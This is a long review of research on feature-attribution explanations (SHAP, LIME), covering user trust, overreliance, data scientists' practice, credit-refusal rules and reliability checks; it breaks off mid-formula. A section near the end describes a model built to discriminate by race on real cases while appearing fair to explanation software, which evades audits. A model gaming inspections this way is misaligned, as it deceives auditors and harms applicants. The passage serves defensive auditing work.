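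In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used a mock diet app to test how empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed their details because the algorithm needed them.

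| | None | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Median trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Eight out of ten people said the empty text made the algorithm clearer. The salad result is less secure, because a gap of four people between two groups of ten would arise about 9 per cent of the time even if the empty text had no effect. Eiband and colleagues rightly give only a descriptive account.

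The explanation of the salad was also not quite empty, because it promised that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise of the best result is a new claim about the salad, and the four people who chose the salad said they had wanted the best possible result for the mother. A cleaner test would make the same promise to every group. The experiment is a good argument for including an empty explanation as a control, as the paper recommends, because comparing an explanation only with no explanation cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of having some text on the screen.

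Poor explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This is evidence that an explanation does not always make a model look more competent. Underestimating accuracy is a different error from overtrust, and it can happen when a model is accurate for reasons that look strange to people.

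Other researchers have tested explanations that are plainly false. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Morrison and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify birds with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes correct and sometimes inconsistent with the picture. False explanations made people less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds. Spitzer and colleagues found the same with written explanations of architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later classified buildings without the AI. The false explanations had apparently taught them something wrong, and counting how often people accept the AI's predictions would not detect that harm.

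People's accuracy in these experiments can fall because a nonsensical explanation leads them to reject correct advice, or because a persuasive one leads them to accept wrong advice, which is overreliance. To tell these apart, researchers have to pair both true and false explanations with both right and wrong advice and report the results for all four combinations.

The flaws in the bird explanations were also visible to anyone who looked closely. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), another study with birds, counts an explanation as low in quality if only one of its two example photographs shows the species the AI suggested. A birdwatcher can spot that mismatch, but nobody can tell from looking at a bar of 11 points that it should be 18.

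### Unlabelled numbers

Attributions consist of numbers, and numbers may impress people in a way that words do not. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021; CHI 2024), in *The Who in XAI*, studied this with 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined that they were stranded space explorers and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All the robots moved in exactly the same way. They differed only in the commentary on the screen:

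- One gave reasons in everyday language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One stated each action without a reason ("I will stand still").
- One displayed a column of numbers with up to eight decimal places and no labels.

The numbers were Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how well each possible action would turn out. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

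Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. The robot that gave reasons generally ranked first in both groups. The AI students found the robot with plain statements easier to understand than the one with numbers, but ranked the one with numbers as more intelligent. The online workers preferred plain statements to numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they showed no significant preference among the three robots.

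The two groups gave different reasons for trusting the numbers. The students took numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work, and many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, even if they did not understand the numbers yet. One wrote that the mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Some of the online workers were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent", one explained. Training in AI did not protect the students from overrating numbers, and overall they ranked the numerical robot higher than the online workers did.

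Ehsan and colleagues call this faith unwarranted because people valued the numbers more than was justified, often without understanding them. Only a small minority of the students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. But the numbers were the most faithful of the three commentaries, since they showed how the robot decided. The popular everyday reasons came from a separate language model designed to sound like a person thinking aloud. Participants thus preferred the plausible explanation to the faithful one, which is a problem for anyone who chooses an explanation method by its popularity.

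The experiment measured rankings, not decisions, and because it didn't allow ties, people had to express a preference even if they barely had one. The groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, although their ages and levels of education were similar. Still, the written comments are direct evidence of what people believed.

People do not always like numbers in explanations. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people who saw several kinds of explanation for bird identifications complained that the coefficients were unclear and the numbers overwhelming, though they liked a single final score. An attribution chart falls between these cases. It has labels, unlike the robot's numbers, but Rago and colleagues found that a label and a note do not ensure that people know what a percentage measures.

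### Errors in written reasoning

Language models can explain an answer with a chain of thought, a written series of steps leading to it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such explanations. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and description of one social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

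| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people noticed a contradiction or an invention, but most missed an omission. Detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where nobody asks readers whether the text contains an error. Omissions were also the most common fault in explanations that six models produced without planted errors. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case not reporting it was reasonable.

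People who reported a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 average when the reasoning was sound. The abstract's conclusion that people equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws" is therefore too strong. However, some of the people who reported the error may have looked harder because they already distrusted the verdict.

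Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" to some explanations and "definitely" or "without doubt" to others. Readers reported errors in 50.4 per cent of hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. But the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording makes a gap in the reasoning harder to notice.

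The layout of the reasoning may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. GPT-5 wrote all the explanations, and the researchers planted one error in some of them.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
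| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority answer of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The most popular format, which puts the plan first, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants found 57.1 per cent of the errors in it, compared with 95.5 per cent in plain step-by-step reasoning, which is a large difference even in a small study. The differences in false alarms are much less certain, because each person judged each format only once in this task. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent would fit 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

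Lim and colleagues conclude that preference and performance diverge, but this holds for only some of their questions. More participants chose plain step-by-step reasoning than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect, and they were right. Overall preference seems to reflect other qualities, such as confidence in a decision, for which the plan-first format got the most votes.

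Neither experiment on written reasoning can replace a test of attributions. Readers can compare the claims in a written explanation with the picture, the question or each other, so contradictions and inventions are easy to catch. A bar chart contains no such claims, and even a badly wrong SHAP chart adds up to the right total. Errors in attributions are more like the omissions that people missed, because nothing on the page looks out of place. The formats also convey confidence differently, text through words like "definitely" and charts through decimal places.

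These experiments also did not test faithfulness, because a chain of thought can have no errors and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Uncertainty about the prediction and about the explanation

A lender could warn readers about uncertainty in the prediction, such as whether the applicant will default, or uncertainty in the explanation, such as whether the bar for debt should be 18 or 14. Either can be large when the other is small. In Hwang and colleagues' reruns, the leading features kept changing for an applicant with a 94 per cent predicted probability of bad credit risk.

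Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested a display of the first kind. Five medical experts looked at nine pictures of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to those six.

Wang and colleagues infer that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. The design does not quite support this, since every group had the scores. The researchers had also chosen three of the six wrong predictions because their uncertainty scores were low. An expert who followed the score had good reason to trust the model in those three cases, and the total of 12 does not separate them from the high-score cases.

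Next, the experts saw which parts of the picture accounted for the model's uncertainty. They then tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with a high uncertainty score. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with a low score. Confidence rose in four of those responses, and each time the expert said the highlighted source of uncertainty matched their own. This fits Fok and Weld's suggestion that people feel reassured by an explanation that agrees with them, though four responses are very little evidence.

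*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, with 196 participants. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures for models that read handwritten digits. The other 100 also saw a map of the whole dataset, shaded by each model's certainty, with examples of digits it classified with high or low certainty. This too is uncertainty about predictions, so a map showing high certainty would not indicate whether an attribution for one of the digits was accurate.

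A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the prediction, for instance that the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been $17,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range of such values, perhaps any debt from $12,000 to $17,000. This range does not express uncertainty. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation, in a study where 236 people estimated house prices.

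Only the group shown intervals made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations, and only that group chose more often to let the AI decide. The AI was generally more accurate than the participants, so relying on it more was probably sensible. The differences between types of explanation were not significant, so the abstract's claim that intervals were clearly superior to the others is too strong. The intervals also did not help people predict the AI's answers, and their effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

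The range "$12,000 to $17,000" describes debts that would lead to approval, but a reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error. The software may have estimated both ends badly.

None of these three studies showed participants the error in the attributions themselves. A trial could give one group of loan officers the usual chart and another group either the same chart with an error bar on each feature or the results of five reruns side by side. Researchers should then ask the officers which features they can confidently rank, since agreement with the refusal would not show whether they had understood the error bars. Error bars might discourage people from ranking bars of similar length, or they might add to the impression of precision that the robot's unlabelled numbers gave. Hedged wording made only a small difference in Park and colleagues' experiment, so a mild warning under the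 chart may not be enough.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can change what people have to do before they use an explanation, rather than the explanation itself. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes people think, for example by asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such functions reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing an explanation alongside the AI's recommendation.

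Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to perform better with the designs they trusted and liked less. A company that chose its design from a satisfaction survey might therefore reject the version that prevented more mistakes. The diet app and the robots point to the same problem with relying on ratings, since people gave good ratings to empty text and to reasons from a separate model.

Cognitive forcing also helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Those who dislike such work, and so benefited less, may also be the most likely to accept an answer without checking it. Experienced loan officers might also learn to enter a quick guess just to reach the next screen, which a short experiment would be unlikely to reveal.

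Judging a case before seeing the model's answer, which also seemed to help in the apartment experiments, gives people something to compare with that answer but not with the explanation. A loan officer who reads the file first may form a view on whether the applicant will repay, and so catch a mistaken refusal, but would have no independent figure for debt to compare with the 18 in the chart.

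## How data scientists, researchers and lenders use attributions in practice

Loan officers see attribution charts from software that data scientists set up. The data scientists often use the same kind of chart to look for faults in their own data and models. They should be harder to mislead than loan officers because they know how models work and can rerun the software.

### Finding faults in the data

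Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work. They then built six common problems into a task for 11 employees of a large technology company. The task used 1994 census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The other six had charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show exactly what it computes.

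| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate labels | used "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" for the same group | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | included education twice, under different names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | grouped working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
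| Changes over time | asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | asked how to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

A data scientist could answer the last two questions from general knowledge. Participants noticed the other four problems, which were all in the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

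The charts accurately showed that the altered ages made the model's predictions jump at 38, so a more accurate attribution would not have helped two participants who did not recognize the fault. One, who used a GAM, saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The other ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test could not have revealed the fault because the model had learned from the same faulty data.

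Some participants trusted SHAP because of its reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its values, lost trust in it, and eventually stopped relying on it.

Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without charts. Their sessions are good evidence that the charts were not enough to make people notice faults, but people without charts might have noticed even fewer.

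### Describing the charts and approving the model

Kaur and colleagues followed the sessions with a survey of 197 people who had experience of machine learning. Each saw charts from either SHAP or the GAM and described what the axes measured. The researchers graded the descriptions of the axis that shows each feature's score:

| Description of the score | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of the whole model |
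|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Many people in the bottom row thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income class. The table combines both tools, so it does not show what share of people understood SHAP. SHAP users did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about reading the charts, and they found the task more demanding. People who only copied the title "SHAP value" may have known more than they wrote.

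About half the participants saw charts with scrambled feature names, which made the least important features appear the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that many sensed something odd. But few said they were suspicious, and one explained why the top features in a scrambled chart made sense. Their ratings of the model's readiness for use did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw correct charts.

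Across all groups, 18.3 per cent rated the model's readiness as low and 14.2 per cent were neutral, while the remaining two-thirds or so leaned towards using it. People are probably more lenient in a survey than at work, because approving a bad model in a survey has no consequences. The model was also about 90 per cent accurate on test data, so there was some reason to approve it.

People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This is only a correlation, and AI students, by contrast, were impressed by a robot's unlabelled numbers. Data scientists may also know SHAP better now than they did in 2020. However, in a 2024 study by Rago and colleagues, medical students did no better than guessing when asked what SHAP's percentages meant.

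### Choosing between charts that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

All but one of the 25 thought it pointless to compare the numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They checked whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal. A past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first and against it in the second. This person would have trusted the model's prediction after seeing the first explanation but not the second.

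Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. Feature agreement resembles the top-$k$ overlap described earlier but divides the number of shared features by $k$. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method lists debt, income and history, and another lists savings, debt and income, the feature agreement is 2/3 but the rank agreement is zero, because debt and income are each one place lower in the second list. Rank agreement can therefore be low even when two lists are similar.

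The team compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples to get stable results, so sampling error can explain little of the disagreement. For news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

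The results for a neural network trained on COMPAS data suggest a reason for much of the disagreement. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, but the two pairs agreed much less with each other. The second pair also depends on how far a feature's value is from a baseline (for integrated gradients) or from zero (for gradient × input). If a lender's model is very sensitive to income but the applicant's income is close to the baseline, income gets a large gradient and a small integrated gradient, and both values are correct.

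To see how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers five pairs of explanations, selected because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement in a pair that included KernelSHAP, they chose it 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.0 per cent for gradient × input. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- The method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33 per cent).
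- The explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23 per cent).

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved these with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. The other two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's introduction reports that 86 per cent of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but this is 12 of the 14 who had encountered disagreements, and fewer than half of all 25 participants.

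A data scientist who chooses the explanation that matches intuition defeats much of the purpose of having one. If a model relies on something it should not, a faithful chart will look wrong, and the data scientist will discard it. The experiments on overreliance could not detect the effect of this selection, because the researchers chose the explanations. At work, a loan officer may see only the chart that a data scientist found most convincing.

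### Treating attributions as facts about the world

Researchers also use attributions to learn about customers, patients or markets. The lender's chart supports the statement "debt added 18 points to this model's estimate". A researcher who instead writes that debt drives default is making a claim about borrowers, and what the model learned may not be true of them.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. By its count, 42.5 per cent treated attributions as evidence about the real outcome. The rate was 16.1 per cent among the 56 studies in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the other 125.

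These percentages are rough. The team stopped its general search after finding 150 suitable papers, so the sample may not represent the field. A language model helped to classify the papers, and people re-examined the cases where its labels differed from theirs. The written criteria for misuse require a severity score of 4, but the scale in the published prompt stops at 3, so it is unclear how strict the test was. The definition of misuse is also broad, since it includes saying that a feature "is associated with" the outcome, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the feature causes it.

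To test whether such claims are safe, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets with 10, 20 or 30 features, using known formulas of varying complexity. They trained several kinds of model on each dataset and kept the best. They then tested whether a feature's attribution in that model's explanations implied the same direction of change as the true formula when the feature rose or fell. They also tested whether the features had the same order of importance as they would if SHAP or LIME explained the true formula directly.

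SHAP and LIME did well on average, but in the worst datasets the rank correlation between SHAP's order of importance and the true order fell to about 0.5. LIME's worst score for direction was about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Researchers with real data have no true formula to compare with, so they cannot tell directly whether the explanations are this inaccurate for their dataset.

SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 higher when the model's accuracy was five percentage points higher. But accuracy was not enough to make feature rankings consistent. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another, although the accuracies of all ten models were within three percentage points of each other.

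Correlation between features did more damage than any other property of the data, even though each dataset had at most one correlated pair. At the highest correlation setting, one feature was an exact copy of the other, so no amount of data could show which of the two the true formula used. Real loan files contain many correlated features, so the problem could be worse there.

### Agreement between models as a warning signal

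Wang and colleagues suggest a check that does not require the true formula. The analyst trains several models of nearly equal accuracy, ranks the features in each, and calculates the average correlation between the rankings. The team tested whether datasets with more agreement also had more accurate explanations, and compared this with a simpler check of how often the models predicted the same class:

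| Explanation method | Type of agreement | Correlation with correct direction | Correlation with correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | rankings | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | rankings | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

If equally accurate models rank the features differently, a researcher has good reason to doubt any one ranking. When the models agree, the researcher learns much less about the direction of a feature's effect, so agreement gives little support to a claim that more debt means more default. Agreement on predictions is almost no evidence that the order of importance is right.

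Agreement between models could also be less reassuring in real research than in these simulations, where the models had access to every feature in the true formula. Suppose losing a job makes people both run up debt and miss payments, but the lender does not record job losses. Every accurate model may then rank debt first, even though debt is partly a stand-in for job loss.

Averaging the attributions of ten good models did not solve the problem. The paper is inconsistent about how averaging affected SHAP's direction score, which improved according to the main text but fell significantly according to the appendix.

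Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to select features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated those features' effects with a method designed for causal questions. With this approach, a misleading attribution may waste some effort, but it does not become the study's conclusion.

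### Reasons for a refused loan

US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, and attributions are one way to choose them. The duty is much older than SHAP. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history from 1976, which gives a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples of useful reasons.

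The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on the rule. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

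An applicant may therefore see only "debt" and "income" in the letter, without the 18 and the 12. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on a public credit dataset and found instability near the top of the ranking. For such a letter, that instability matters much more than errors in the attribution values.

CFPB does not require any particular method for choosing the reasons. For a credit scoring system, it accepts a comparison of the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this invented scorecard, where more points are better:

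| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Income | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| History | 15 | 27 | 25 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on debt (15 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on income (20 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could give either debt or income as the first reason. For a scorecard that only adds up points, these gaps equal the sizes of the marginal Shapley values, with each comparison group as the background data. The commentary therefore allowed a choice of background before SHAP existed.

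The CFPB also accepts other methods that produce "substantially similar" results. This standard is hard to apply to a black-box model, which has no separate score for each factor to compare with an average. The requirement to name only factors that the system scored is easier to apply. It is a reason to avoid conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. A lender who named that feature would be giving a false reason.

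In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with one on the proper use of sample forms for refusal letters (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not change the regulation that requires lenders to give accurate reasons. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

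European law has moved towards explanations of individual decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Rerunning a model with a different debt measures that change directly, unlike the Shapley value of 18.

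Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The American commentary comes closest to setting a standard of accuracy, because it requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored. But neither it nor the two European provisions set a maximum error for an attribution or require the reasons to stay the same when the lender reruns the software. A lender could run SHAP once with 100 background rows and send the resulting reasons without checking whether a second run would change them.

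An unstable explanation does not by itself cause a loan refusal, because the model makes that decision. It could still do harm if an applicant spent a year paying off debt because of the letter when low income was the main obstacle, or if an auditor missed discrimination because the relevant feature had dropped down the list. The studies by Kaur, Krishna, Wang and their colleagues document habits that make such mistakes more likely, but they do not trace any harm to an unstable attribution. An applicant would struggle to discover such harm, since the letter gives the result of a single run and only the lender has the model and background data needed for another.

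## Checks and reporting rules that make attributions more reliable

A refused applicant cannot rerun the lender's software, so the lender has to find errors in an attribution before sending the refusal letter. The eight steps below are ordered roughly from least to most expensive. A lender that fails an early step should fix the problem before paying for the later ones.

| Step | Fault it can detect | Fault it misses |
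|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question and the estimand | a method that answers a different question | mistakes in the calculation |
| 2. Record the background or baseline and the number of samples | an unsuitable comparison group | an order that is due to chance |
| 3. Add samples until the ranking settles | sampling error | a poor choice of estimand |
| 4. Rerun with new seeds | an order that changes from run to run | an error that every run repeats, as with cluster centres |
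| 5. Retrain the model | reasons that depend on an accident of training | a chart that is wrong for the model in use |
| 6. Compare with a randomised model | a method that ignores what the model learned | wrong scores from a method that does respond to training |
| 7. Test on a planted feature | software bugs and missed causes | failures on other kinds of feature |
| 8. Test with the intended users on cases where the model is wrong | misreading and overreliance | wrong bars that do not affect anyone's answers |

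As part of the first step, Sarpong and Commey want reports to state whether an attribution divides up a probability or a raw score such as log-odds. A rise in risk from 50 to 80 per cent is about the same size in log-odds as a rise from 80 to 94 per cent, but the first is 30 percentage points and the second is 14. The bars in an attribution chart can therefore have quite different relative lengths on the two scales, even for the same model and applicant.

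A chart may not be reproducible even if its random seed is recorded. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting had no effect when the software sampled only some of the feature subsets. A lender should compare two runs with the same seed before relying on it.

For the planted feature, the lender could train a copy of its model on data in which an invented branch code decides some of the outcomes. It should then change the branch code on a few files to confirm that the copy uses it. If it does, but the branch code has only a short bar in the charts for those files, the explanation is wrong.

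Tests with users need more people than most lenders would expect. Suppose officers with the usual chart accept 40 per cent of wrong predictions, and officers with a new chart accept 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the lender needs about 385 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If each officer judges ten such files, each group needs at least 39 officers, and more if some officers are consistently more trusting than others.

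### Five runs of one explanation

Suppose another applicant has a predicted risk of 60 per cent, and the model uses four features. The software can try all 16 subsets, so the only randomness is in the background. The lender decides in advance on five runs, each with 100 newly drawn accepted applicants:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
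| Background average | 23 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Debt | 18 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Income | 9 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Savings | 8 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1.9 |
| History | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |

The attributions in every run add up to 60, with debt ranked first and history last. Income ranks above savings in four of the five runs, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because two features with equal true values would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5 per cent of the time.

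The differences between the two bars are more informative than the count. Income minus savings is 1, 5, −3, 3 and 4 in the five runs, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.16. For five runs, the 95 per cent interval for the true difference is

$$2 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{3.16}{\sqrt{5}} = 2 \pm 3.9,$$

or −1.9 to 5.9. It includes zero, so the order of income and savings is not settled. The interval for debt minus income is 4.4 to 11.6, and the interval for savings minus history is 2.6 to 9.4, so those two orders are fairly safe. The lender's report could read:

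> Debt added most to the predicted risk, at 18 points (range 16 to 20). Income and savings added about 10 and 8 points, and we cannot say which added more. History added 2 points. The figures are marginal Shapley values that compare the applicant with accepted applicants. The range reflects only the variation from sampling different accepted applicants.

The tie between income and savings matters if the lender's letter gives two reasons, because a single run of the software would then choose between them partly by chance. It doesn't matter if the letter gives three, because both are included.

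Computing time is a weak reason to skip the reruns. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to produce one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, five runs would take less than a minute for one refused applicant, though five days for the whole group.

### When to stop sampling

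A lender that wants to break the tie might keep adding runs until the interval excludes zero. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* warns against this, because each new look at the data is another chance of a false positive. If the true attributions for income and savings were equal, and the lender ran an ordinary 5 per cent test after each of ten equal batches of runs, it would wrongly rank one above the other about 19 per cent of the time.

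The paper offers two remedies. The first is a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold so that the user may look as often as they like. The second throws away the samples for the two features in doubt and draws new ones, with a sample size calculated from the first attempt. At the 5 per cent level, each feature needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

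samples, where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two estimates and $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of single samples. If the variances add up to 0.04, a difference of 0.1 needs about 15 samples and a difference of 0.01 needs about 1,540. Fresh samples are practical only when the software estimates each feature separately. KernelSHAP estimates all features from the same subsets, so it would have to start again from nothing.

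Both remedies can be inconclusive. The paper's related test of finished explanations on the German Credit data, run at an error rate of 5 per cent, could not confirm even the first-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the applicants examined. For one applicant, it confirmed the order of the top six features. A lender using this procedure may therefore have to report a tie for first place.

### A model built to pass inspection

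The steps so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the person who checks. *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (Slack, 2022) describes a model that exploits the artificial inputs in LIME and SHAP. The model discriminates when an input looks like a real person and makes fair decisions when it looks like one of the people invented by the explanation software. In a demonstration on the COMPAS data, the model decided real cases on race alone, but the explanations did not show race as important.

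More samples and new seeds would make this chart more precise but still false. Sarpong and Commey suggest restricting the explanation software to realistic inputs, so that the model can no longer distinguish an inspection from a real case. An auditor can also skip the chart and compare decisions on real applicants who are similar except for race.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which calculate a range of plausible values for each attribution without repeated runs. These methods fit the same weighted regressions as LIME and KernelSHAP but treat the gap between the regression's predictions and the model's scores as random error. The range depends on the size of that error and the number of altered inputs. Its midpoint is the value LIME or KernelSHAP would give with the same altered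 inputs.

To test the intervals, the team explained each case with 100 altered inputs and checked how often the 95 per cent interval contained the answer from 10,000:

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's intervals contain the true value about as often as stated. BayesSHAP's intervals are too narrow on both tabular datasets. On COMPAS they miss the true value 12 per cent of the time, more than twice the stated rate.

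The same calculation can predict how many more altered inputs an explanation needs. The formula is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

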